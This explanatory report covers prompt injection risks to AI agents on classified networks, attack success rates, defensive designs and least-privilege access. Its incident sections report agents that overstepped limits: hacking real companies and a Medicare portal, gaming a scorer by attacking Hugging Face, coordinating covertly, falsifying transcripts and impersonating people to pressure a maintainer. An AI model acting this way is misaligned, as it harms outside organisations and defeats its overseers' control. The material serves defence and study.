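Intelligence agencies have to read what adversaries write, so they can't simply keep adversaries' text off their networks. Captured phones and papers are an obvious way for it to get in. In 1943 British intelligence floated a corpse ashore in Spain with forged letters, which helped persuade the German command that the Allies would land in Greece and Sardinia rather than Sicily. Those letters had to convince experienced officers, whereas a letter with hidden instructions for an AI agent only has to affect a model, and it can go unnoticed among ten thousand others that no officer will ever open.

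Anyone who suspects that a channel is tapped can likewise plant instructions in the messages they send over it. Open-source feeds (news sites, social media, foreign government pages) are even easier to use, since anybody can publish and the agency collects the material itself. Software developers import code with comments and instruction files that a coding agent will read. Reports from allies may quote material that the ally got from an adversary, and they carry a trusted partner's name.

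This risk is inferred from what agencies collect, not from a known attack on a classified network. But a guard between networks would be unlikely to block an ordinary sentence in a captured letter, and removing every sentence that might influence a model would also remove much of what the analysts wanted.

### What an attack can do without the internet

The usual goal of prompt injection in commercial software is to send data to the attacker. An air gap blocks the direct way to do this but leaves many others that need no outside connection.

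The simplest attack is to alter a summary. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a test scenario in which an assistant checks a user's email for anything urgent. Text in a marketing message leads it to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees a normal list and misses the deadline. A similar attack on a military assistant could omit one troop movement from a morning brief. In a coding scenario, an agent that should be fixing a bug inserts a backdoor, a hidden way into the program, which an attacker could use later and on another network.

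An agent with a messaging tool could also send a restricted report to the wrong office, or a request for help to a desk that nobody staffs at night. An agent with write access could change the coordinates in a record, and later readers would assume the new ones were correct.

Some agents save notes for later sessions, which can let an attack persist beyond the session in which it began. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list memory among the components that an attacker can exploit. If a letter it reads on Monday leads an agent to save a note that a certain source is unreliable, the agent will read that note on Thursday as part of its own background. An investigator who reviews only Thursday's session will find nothing suspicious, because the letter is no longer in the prompt. Where agents share a memory or an index, one document can affect many of them.

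### Measured success rates

Dziemian and colleagues report on a large public competition that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran with several AI developers, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. About 3.2 per cent of attempts (8,648) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were not reliably safer.

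Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could read the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The bound does not cover attacks that unfold over several turns, which they did not test.

Gray Swan also tests models against collections of strong attacks and reports how often an attacker succeeds within a fixed number of tries. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives these figures for a 2025 model. In July 2026, Anthropic published results for its own and rival models in the system card (a developer's report on a model's tests) for Claude Opus 5. The newest figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private to keep them out of training data. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker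 Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* both cover the tracker.

| Model | Attacker's success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% in 1 attempt, 33.6% in 10, 63% in 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% in 1, 5.5% in 15 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% in 1, 2.0% in 15 | Anthropic |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% in 15 | Anthropic |
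| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% in 1, 20.0% in 15 | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% in 15 | Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% in 15 | iAfrica |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% on the same tracker | Fakti.bg |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% in 15 | iAfrica |

Attack success rates from different tests aren't directly comparable. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time in the competition, which counted every attempt, including clumsy ones, and 4.7 per cent of the time when the attacks were chosen for their strength.

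The two worst results in the table are from open-weight models, which are convenient for a closed network because anyone can download and run them. NVIDIA, which makes Nemotron, is one of the eight companies with a May 2026 agreement to supply AI for classified use, though Nemotron itself may not be used there.

An agent's vulnerability to hidden instructions depends on its task as well as its model. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 ran without extra safeguards, 0.45 per cent of attacks succeeded in coding tests and 29.7 per cent in browser tests. The two tests used different attackers, but an official who saw only the coding figure would badly underestimate the risk to a browsing agent.

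### Why a 1 per cent success rate matters

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a published attack success rate of 1 per cent as a meaningful risk. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is about 10 per cent for 10 attempts, 50 per cent for 69 and 63 per cent for 100. An adversary who can publish 300 articles for an agency to collect would have about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

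The formula overstates the danger to any one target because real attempts are not independent. For Claude Opus 4.5, it predicts a 99 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, but the measured figure was 63 per cent. Anthropic's coding tests of Opus 5 show why. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and about 45 of the 8,000 attempts (0.56 per cent) succeeded. Successes spread at random would have broken about 27 scenarios. These broke only 13, because some scenarios were more vulnerable than others, and the rest withstood all 200 attempts. A success rate of about one in 180 was still enough to break a third of the scenarios.

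Anthropic calls this test deliberately permissive. The attacker in the test could practise on the same scenarios, while a real attacker seldom knows the target's set-up and risks detection with every failed attempt. An attacker outside a closed network has a further disadvantage, because they can't see whether a planted document worked.

An attacker can practise outside the agency's network if the agency uses a commercial model that he can also rent or download. His copy need not match the agency's agent exactly, because Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and against several families of models. David C advises defenders to watch for failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine his method. If he does this outside the network, the agency may never see those failures.

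### Filters and training

Most defences try to make the model less likely to act on hostile text. The simplest is to mark retrieved documents clearly as data. Microsoft calls its version spotlighting, and David C reports that such marking makes attacks harder. He is less confident in lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

A filter is a second, smaller model that examines incoming text and blocks whatever looks like an attack. VentureBeat reports that Meta's filter, combined with a program that audits the agent's behaviour, cut the success rate of attacks from 17.6 to 1.75 per cent on AgentDojo, a public set of 97 everyday agent tasks. Blocking a document also keeps the agent from seeing the information in it. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes research in which an agent behind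 a filter called PromptGuard completed only 16.19 per cent of its users' tasks while under one kind of attack.

A filter that discards suspicious documents could do serious harm in intelligence work because those documents are evidence. An adversary could also add a crude prompt injection to a genuine order so that the filter hides the order from analysts. Sending blocked documents to a person for review would be safer, but it would take that person's time.

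Developers try to train models to resist hidden instructions. They attack a model with automated tools, keep the attacks that work and retrain the model to withstand them. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training an attacking model for this purpose, partly because the company's latest models had already saturated the usual robustness tests.

Training a model on more attacks does not always make it more resistant. Researchers from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm, whose work Help Net Security covered, ran two attack tools against the same small model. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. They retrained a copy of the model on each collection and tried new attacks on 40 tasks already known to be weak spots. At worst, the attacks succeeded in 19 tasks against the copy trained on the larger collection and in 11 against the other. The sample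 is small, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups. The researchers think the tools mostly reworded a few tricks, so the model learned to resist those and little else.

The researchers then rewarded the attack tool for finding new techniques, and trained the agent to check before each action whether it served the user's request. After this training, standard attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark worked less than 0.5 per cent of the time. The share of ordinary tasks the agent completed rose slightly, from 61.86 per cent to 64.95 per cent. Attackers who rewrote their text about 250 times could still exploit up to 10 per cent of the weak spots.

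Developers get their best results by combining defences. In Anthropic's browser tests, one layer inspected tool outputs and another blocked dangerous actions before the agent could carry them out. With both layers on, none of the 1,290 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, compared with 3.7 per cent without them. This result led The Decoder to say in a headline that Opus 5 may have solved the problem in browsers. Even if the attempts were independent, though, a true success rate of about 0.2 per cent could still produce no successes in 1,290 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues also cite earlier defences that had no reported successful attacks until attackers adapted to them. The two layers are part of Anthropic's product, so an agency that installs only the model has to build its own.

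### Keeping the plan away from the documents

Another approach is to limit what an agent can do when hostile text fools its model, on the assumption that this will sometimes happen. David C cites a rule, from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent reading a captured enemy letter would then have no rights on the network, because the enemy has none. It could still summarise the letter, but it could not send or change anything.

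*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes six ways to apply a similar principle: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text in a document can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing to the agent, which also can't use what it finds |
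| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads any document | Change the content that goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a short answer in a fixed form | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Dual model | One model has tools and never sees documents; another reads them and has no tools | Falsify the values that the second model returns |
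| Code, then execute | The model writes a program from the request, and the program handles the documents | Falsify values inside the program |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request from the prompt once it is no longer needed | Influence the steps that still include the document |

These patterns protect the agent by making it less flexible. An agent that fixes its plan in advance can't follow an unexpected lead in the third letter, and following such leads is often why an analyst wanted an agent.

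*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich that develops the dual-model and code patterns furthest. CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", attaches permissions to particular pieces of data, like Hardy's remedy.

Suppose the major asks for the date of every bridge crossing mentioned in the captured letters and wants the list sent to Captain Reyes. CaMeL would handle this in four steps.

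1. A privileged model reads the major's request, but none of the letters, and writes a short program: fetch the letters, extract the dates, look up Reyes in the directory, send the list.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the letters and returns the dates.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those records against a policy. One rule might be that a recipient's address must come from the user or the directory.

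An instruction in a letter to copy in another address has no effect, because the program has no such step and the quarantined model can't add one. If the major had instead told the agent to reply to whatever address the letter gave, the interpreter would detect that the address came from an untrusted source and would either block the reply or prompt her for a decision. The same records can carry classification labels, which a later section covers. Microsoft's FIDES also uses information-flow rules to block injections.

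The guarantee depends on a correct interpreter and sound policies, not on either model recognising an attack. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) lists the rules for releasing data among the things such designs rely on. Someone in the command would have to write those rules for every tool. Zhou and Zhang also say that a document may supply facts for a decision without gaining the authority to approve anything, and the rules would need to respect that distinction. If the rules are too strict, users face constant requests for approval and may start approving them without reading them.

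CaMeL completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. Some of the lost tasks, such as carrying out whatever a message asks for, are hard for any design of this kind to allow. A military staff may have more of these tasks than AgentDojo does, because orders and requests for support arrive in messages.

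Debenedetti and colleagues state that CaMeL also does not defend against text that only causes a model to summarise a document wrongly. The interpreter would still send the list to the right captain, but with one crossing missing. This is a large gap for an intelligence agency, whose main product is a written account of what its sources contain.

The map-reduce pattern limits the damage by having a separate model read each letter, so a hostile letter can corrupt its own entry but not the entries for the other 200. The major can check a surprising entry against its letter if the agent cites the letter and she has time to open it. An omission is harder to catch, so every letter needs an entry, even when the answer is "no crossing mentioned".

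## Agents that exceed their authorization without an attacker

An agent can take steps that nobody authorized even when no attacker is involved, the documents it reads contain nothing deceptive, and the user is entitled to request the task. The gym-booking assistant that removed a stranger from a waiting list is a small example.

Suppose a staff officer asks an agent to update a list of ammunition stocks. The agent could misread her instructions, take "the northern depots" to include those of a neighbouring command, and overwrite that command's records. If the software treats any list without empty fields as finished, the agent could game that specification by filling the gaps with last month's figures. It could also pursue the goal past a boundary by using a password from an old email after the server denies access to one depot's file. Or an administrator may have misconfigured the access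 controls, so that the agent can open a file the officer has no right to see.

Clearer wording would have protected the neighbouring command's records, and a better test of completeness would have caught the old figures. Neither would have stopped the agent from using the password or revealed that the file was open.

Specification gaming means satisfying the stated measure of success without doing what its author wanted. In training, developers call this reward hacking, because the model receives a reward for the wrong behaviour and becomes more likely to repeat it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives an old example in which an agent in a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

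Between April and July 2026, agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute took unauthorized action against real organizations. Most of these incidents involved more than one of the four faults.

### An exercise with a live internet connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) provides the clearest example of a badly configured boundary. Anthropic had given its Claude models capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve hidden text. The models were told in the prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the environment. The models had their usual safety training, but Anthropic had left off the monitoring and the classifiers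 (filters that detect misuse) that protect its public products.

In the most serious incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the simulated target, so it attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials the model then used to continue the attack. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application.

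Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a model's tendency to act as its developers intend. That description fits the research model, which stopped once it had concluded that its target was real. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because in all four of its runs against the same company, the model continued the attack after eventually recognising in its written reasoning that the system was real. Mythos 5 wrote early in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

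The models reached real companies through the open connection and began to attack because of the false prompt. These causes don't explain as well why some of the models continued. Anthropic warns against reading much into the newest model's better conduct, since the three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

### A question about skin medicines

According to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*, the OpenAI model in the Medicare case was researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, and was supposed to use public statistics. Nobody had asked it to break into anything.

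Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs a breach by an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. The article draws on documents that a minister released to the Australian parliament on 23 November. Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or credentials.

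When the permitted route failed, the agent crossed a boundary to pursue a harmless goal. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the breach "not super-sophisticated". OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, some of it non-public. In one of the other cases, TechRadar reports that agents found an exposed access key for a Victorian health reporting system and retrieved configuration information and survey statistics. The password in the ammunition example would have given an agent access in the same way.

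### How 700 agents came to attack Hugging Face

The largest incident began when some agents could not pass ExploitGym, a test OpenAI was running that asks a model to exploit a weakness in software and retrieve a "flag" as proof. None of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have no solution. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, and they worked in sandboxes without direct internet access. But they could all install software from the same internal package store, which had its own internet connection.

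OpenAI had removed several safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents ran without the production classifiers, the system prompts that encourage a model to stay within bounds, or the second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI also did not apply its monitoring of chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts.

Agents that were stuck found a way to leave notes for one another in the package store. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated this with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical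 report, the agents gained code execution on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained production credentials. Later that month, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

Accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In July, Fortune (2026) described them as looking for answers to the test, and OpenAI still says the search for solutions was a primary reason. METR found that within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the flags. The agents had also read that the scorer would reject a flag obtained by the wrong method, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the method, and the attack did not improve their scores.

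Both accounts describe specification gaming, since the agents were trying to get a passing score rather than find a genuine exploit. But a defender would take different precautions depending on the account. Moving the answer key out of the agents' reach would remove the motive in Fortune's account but not the one METR found.

OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to training. One agent had to set a post's update time to a particular value on a practice social-media site, but the interface didn't allow it. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to change the time, and received a reward. This kind of probing became more frequent during one of the training runs for the model that led the attack.

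Messages between agents also weakened their restraint. One agent noted in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorization, although no agent on the board could grant it. Other agents declined to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

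OpenAI limited METR's independent investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and could redact non-public information. METR relied heavily on AI agents, which it says are often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. It reports that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so neither document resolves the discrepancy.

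### Nineteen actions in AISI's tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access. It ran seven models on two practice networks, for a total of 122 runs, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to see what a capable attacker might achieve. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, which occurred in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, so the nine Mythos 5 runs were far from equally serious.

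In that effort, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created several false identities and used them to pressure one of the project's maintainers to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But agents also went beyond the permitted scope in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI had not told them to avoid social engineering (deceiving people to gain access), because it was previously unclear that a model with alignment training needed such an instruction. AISI does not yet know when the agents reasoned as though the people they contacted were real.

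### How long the operators took to notice

| Incident | First known breach | Operator noticed | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's exercises | April | 23–24 July | A review of old transcripts |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | A review of old runs |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems |
| AISI's tests | 25 July | 28 July | An alert about data leaving a test system |

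AISI stopped its runs within an hour of the alert, but by then the agents had been active on the internet for about three days. General security monitoring caught the agents because AISI had no real-time monitoring of the evaluation.

The owners of the affected systems often noticed even less. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not detected the intrusions. Kwon agreed that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, might never have discovered its breach without OpenAI's email. That email arrived 83 days after the break-in, at an address for tip-offs from the public, and staff did not see it for almost 36 hours. In November, Australia's government accepted proposals to make AI companies report such behaviour immediately, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

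Hugging Face detected its attackers and disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

OpenAI had missed several warnings by then. In late May an internal team saw agents using the message board and the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders connected it to agents using the package store to communicate, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of the store. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cyber evaluations two days later. The alerts worked, but the leaders responsible for the response did not understand what the agents' messages meant.

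### From a test sandbox to SIPRNet

These cases may not apply directly to government agents. Most of the agents in them had instructions to hack something, and their operators had removed the safeguards that customers get. AISI reports no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the model's tendency to compromise outside infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with the company's production software and system prompt.

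Government agents also tend to have fewer capabilities. Kahn, the former Pentagon official, described Claude on classified systems as closer to a chatbot, and many of the agents on GenAI.mil seem able to do little beyond reading and drafting. Their sessions are probably short, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they were allowed to reason for longer. An agent that is just a saved configuration for summarising an attached file has no practical way to repeat the Hugging Face attack.

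The comparison is much closer for an agent that runs code, holds real credentials and works for hours. Nobody instructed the Medicare agent to hack, and nobody instructed an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs to do so on 8 May, two months before the Hugging Face breach. That agent had to complete a spreadsheet with links to files it could not open, and it tried to compromise the package store to reach them. Government networks are full of dead links, missing files and expired permissions, any of which could make a routine request impossible to complete.

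An agency that installs only OpenAI's model would have to supply its own equivalents of OpenAI's system prompts, reviewer and monitors, and assign people to answer the alerts. The same is true of the layers that protect Anthropic's browser agent. A military cyber unit may also want some filters turned off, because its defenders have to study attack code.

The models in these incidents are related, but not identical, to those run on classified systems, which have included models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. An internal prototype led the Hugging Face attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not built only for research, also took part and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Like GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 are named products.

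An air gap would have blocked the route to Hugging Face, because the agents needed the package store's connection to the internet. It would not stop agents from moving between systems on the same side of the gap, as OpenAI's agents did when they took over the company's research cluster. If the allegations are true, the contractor's agent on NIPRNet had an outside connection and administrative rights.

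Agencies can't estimate a failure rate for their own agents from these incidents. Anthropic found breaches in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI recorded unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5, a rate nearly 5,000 times as high. The two organisations counted different things and tested different mixes of models, but the gap suggests that the rate depends heavily on the task, the tools and the connection. An agency would have to test its own agents with its own tools, including on tasks the agents can't complete.

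### What developers report about authorized scope

OpenAI says it is training models to report a broken task or stop safely, to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents, and to keep to their original permissions even after finding exposed credentials. In August it said this work was still under way and gave no success rate. About a month later, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope. The decision suggests that OpenAI can detect the problem before release but had not yet fixed it through training.

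Monitoring may also become harder. OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but it improved that monitor knowing what had happened. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's tests of the earlier Astra model had found a substantial decline in how much its chain of thought could reveal about potential misbehaviour. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model of Astra's class uses tools, so it relies heavily on evidence that has become less informative.

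The list of known cases is probably incomplete. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents and, according to Information Age, is spending over $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of records. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it knew of no incidents involving the country's government websites.

AISI and OpenAI both concluded that a model's training cannot be the only thing that keeps an agent within its task. AISI wrote that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries." OpenAI's report recommends several independent controls, including least privilege, isolation and strong authentication.

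## Whose authority an agent acts under, and how its permissions are limited

To limit an agent to the permissions its task requires, a network must first establish which agent is making a request and on whose authority. Surapani and colleagues identify five parties to a typical request: the human user, the organisation that runs the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the tool that carries out the action. In a well-designed system, authority only shrinks as it passes down this chain. The file server at the far end usually receives a credential but little information about the other parties.

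A server authenticates an agent by checking its credential, which establishes who is making the request. Authorization is a separate decision about whether the agent may do what it requests. An agent with a valid credential may still be doing something that nobody delegated to it.

### Three ways for an agent to sign in

In the simplest arrangement, the agent uses its user's login. If a supply officer's agent works this way, the file server treats every request as hers, and the agent can open whatever she can. The log shows her name whether she or the agent deleted a file. To stop the agent, an administrator has to disable her account, which also stops her from working. The contractor in the alleged NIPRNet case reportedly connected Claude Code this way.

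A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. If an agent runs under one, its actions are logged separately from those of the officer using it, and an administrator can disable the agent without locking the officer out. But if 200 officers share the agent, everything it does for them is logged under one name, and disabling the account cuts them all off from the agent. The account also needs enough access for any officer's task, which makes the agent a confused deputy, because its least privileged users can act through it with access they don't have themselves.

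In the third arrangement, the agent has a cryptographic identity of its own and carries a signed, expiring delegation from its user. It could work like this:

1. When a session opens, the platform creates a pair of cryptographic keys for the agent. A trusted authority signs a certificate that ties the keys to this agent and this session.
2. The officer signs in, and an issuing service signs a delegation. It names her, the agent, the task, the permitted operations and the time at which it expires.
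3. The agent's software presents both documents with each request. The file server checks the signatures and the expiry time, whether the operation is on the list, and whether the officer herself still has access.
4. When the session ends, the platform deletes the identity.

| Arrangement | What the log can show | How to stop the agent |
|---|---|---|
| User's own login | The user, whoever acted | Disable the user's account |
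| Service account | The agent, but not which user it served | Disable it for every user |
| Own identity and delegation | The agent, its user and the task | End one session, or let the delegation expire |

*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform that gives every running agent its own certificate. The platform stops an agent after five idle minutes by default and deletes its certificate. It also keeps tool passwords in separate containers, so the model never handles them and hidden instructions can't make it reveal them. Benkovich and Valkov work for the company behind the platform, and their evaluation compares its features with those of rival products but doesn't test its security under attack. An agent's saved files outlast its certificate, so a note planted in one session could still influence the next.

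Short expiry times suit military networks, where a ship or a forward headquarters may lose its connection for hours. A server that can't reach the issuing service can't receive notice that a delegation has been revoked, but it can still use its own clock to enforce the expiry time. However, the agent also can't renew its delegation during the outage.

A delegation proves who authorized the agent, but not that an action serves the task, so it doesn't stop the agent from following instructions hidden in the material it reads. Many older systems accept only ordinary user accounts and can't check a delegation. A gateway can check it and then sign in to the older system itself, but that system's log will show only the gateway.

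### Can software hold a clearance?

A security clearance is based on an investigation of one person's past, including debts, foreign contacts and earlier conduct. The holder also signs a secrecy agreement and can go to prison for breaking it. An AI agent has no such past to investigate and cannot be imprisoned.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) argues that organisations can give trusted employees wide discretion because supervision, professional duty, and the fear of losing a job or a reputation also restrain them. Some of these restraints can be built into software; for instance, a second official's signature can become an approval step. Others have no obvious equivalent. A cleared officer may decide not to open a file that the system lets them open because doing so seems wrong, but an organisation can't assume that an agent will do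 the same.

Another difficulty is that an administrator can replace the model behind an agent overnight and keep the agent's name, whereas an officer who passed an investigation last year is still the same person. One model may also run in thousands of sessions at once, all with the same weaknesses. Tests of a model are the closest equivalent to a background investigation, but an agent's conduct also depends on its task and tools.

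A better approach is to approve the system for a level of information and base each session's access on the permissions of the person using it. The agent could then read a file only if the cloud is approved for that file's classification, the user has the necessary clearance and compartments, and the task requires the file. If a clerk with a secret clearance used an agent approved for top-secret work, the agent could not read top-secret files.

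An agent that monitors an intelligence feed overnight has no signed-in user whose access it can inherit. A named official with the right access would have to sign a delegation for the agent and be accountable for what it does. Giving the agent a standing "clearance" would recreate the problems of service accounts, although it would be easier to administer.

### Least privilege, from roles to tasks

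Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from a mistake and leaves fewer programs and users to investigate after a misuse. They gave the military rule of need-to-know as an example.

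Administrators can determine the smallest set of permissions in several ways. The supply officer might want to know which of three battalions will run short of gearboxes in the next 60 days.

Role-based access control assigns permissions to a job, so a supply officer and her agent can read the supply records of all 40 units in the command. Attribute-based access control also considers facts about the user, the file, the action and the circumstances. A rule might open secret supply records only to a cleared citizen on a government computer during a duty shift. This excludes many people who shouldn't read the records, but the officer meets the conditions for all 40 units. Task-based access control bases permissions on the request, so the agent can read only the gearbox records of three battalions, and only until the task is done.

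Role-based control leaves people with far more access than they use. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a vendor's survey in which cloud accounts used only 1 per cent of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8 per cent of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. Organisations tolerated this because preventing it would have required someone to reset each employee's permissions for each task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) argues that agents remove this obstacle because their tasks arrive as text, so software can work out the permissions when the work is assigned.

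Least privilege has to limit both the tools an agent can use and the arguments it can give them, meaning the values it fills in, such as a unit's name or a date. Otherwise, an agent with a single tool for searching records can still search the wrong ones. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called Progent that checks each tool call and its arguments against a policy. Another system, ToolFence, also checks where a sensitive value came from. Such a check could reject an address copied from a captured letter but accept the same address from the staff directory.

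The data a tool returns also needs limits. The officer's question requires part numbers and quantities, but a maintenance record may also name the mechanic and give the vehicle's location. A tool that returns only three fields keeps the rest out of the prompt, where the model might repeat it. Zhou and Zhang stress that permission to read something is different from permission to pass it on. A tool that sends text to another service therefore needs its own authorization.

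### From 2,000 permissions to two

Parkinson and colleagues give an example from GitHub, a website where programmers keep code in repositories. A programmer connects an agent to GitHub with a token, which works like a password. One common type, the classic token with "repo" scope, gives the agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the programmer can access. The programmer then asks for a summary of the open issues (bug reports and requests) in one public repository, a task that takes two read-only tools.

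In the paper's later worked example, the user has 50 repositories, 48 of them private. If every tool works on every repository, which is a simplification, the token allows 2,000 tool-repository combinations.

| Limit | Tools | Repositories | Combinations | Able to write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic token | 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 800 |
| Only the tools the task needs | 2 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Only the repository the task needs | 40 | 1 | 40 | 16 |
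| Both limits | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The task needs one thousandth of the access the token allows. The excess matters because security researchers showed in 2025 that an instruction hidden in a public repository could lead an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. The attack requires both access to private data and somewhere to write, so removing either would have stopped the theft through GitHub. An agent that lost only its access to private data could still vandalise the public repository.

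On a classified network, folders would correspond to the repositories and the officer's ordinary account to the classic token. Her account would probably also give the agent more access than a single task needs, because it has to cover everything she might do in a year.

### Handing part of the task to a sub-agent

An agent may start a sub-agent to do part of its work. The safe rule is that the sub-agent's permissions must lie within both what its parent holds and what the subtask needs:

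P(sub-agent) ⊆ P(parent) ∩ N(subtask)

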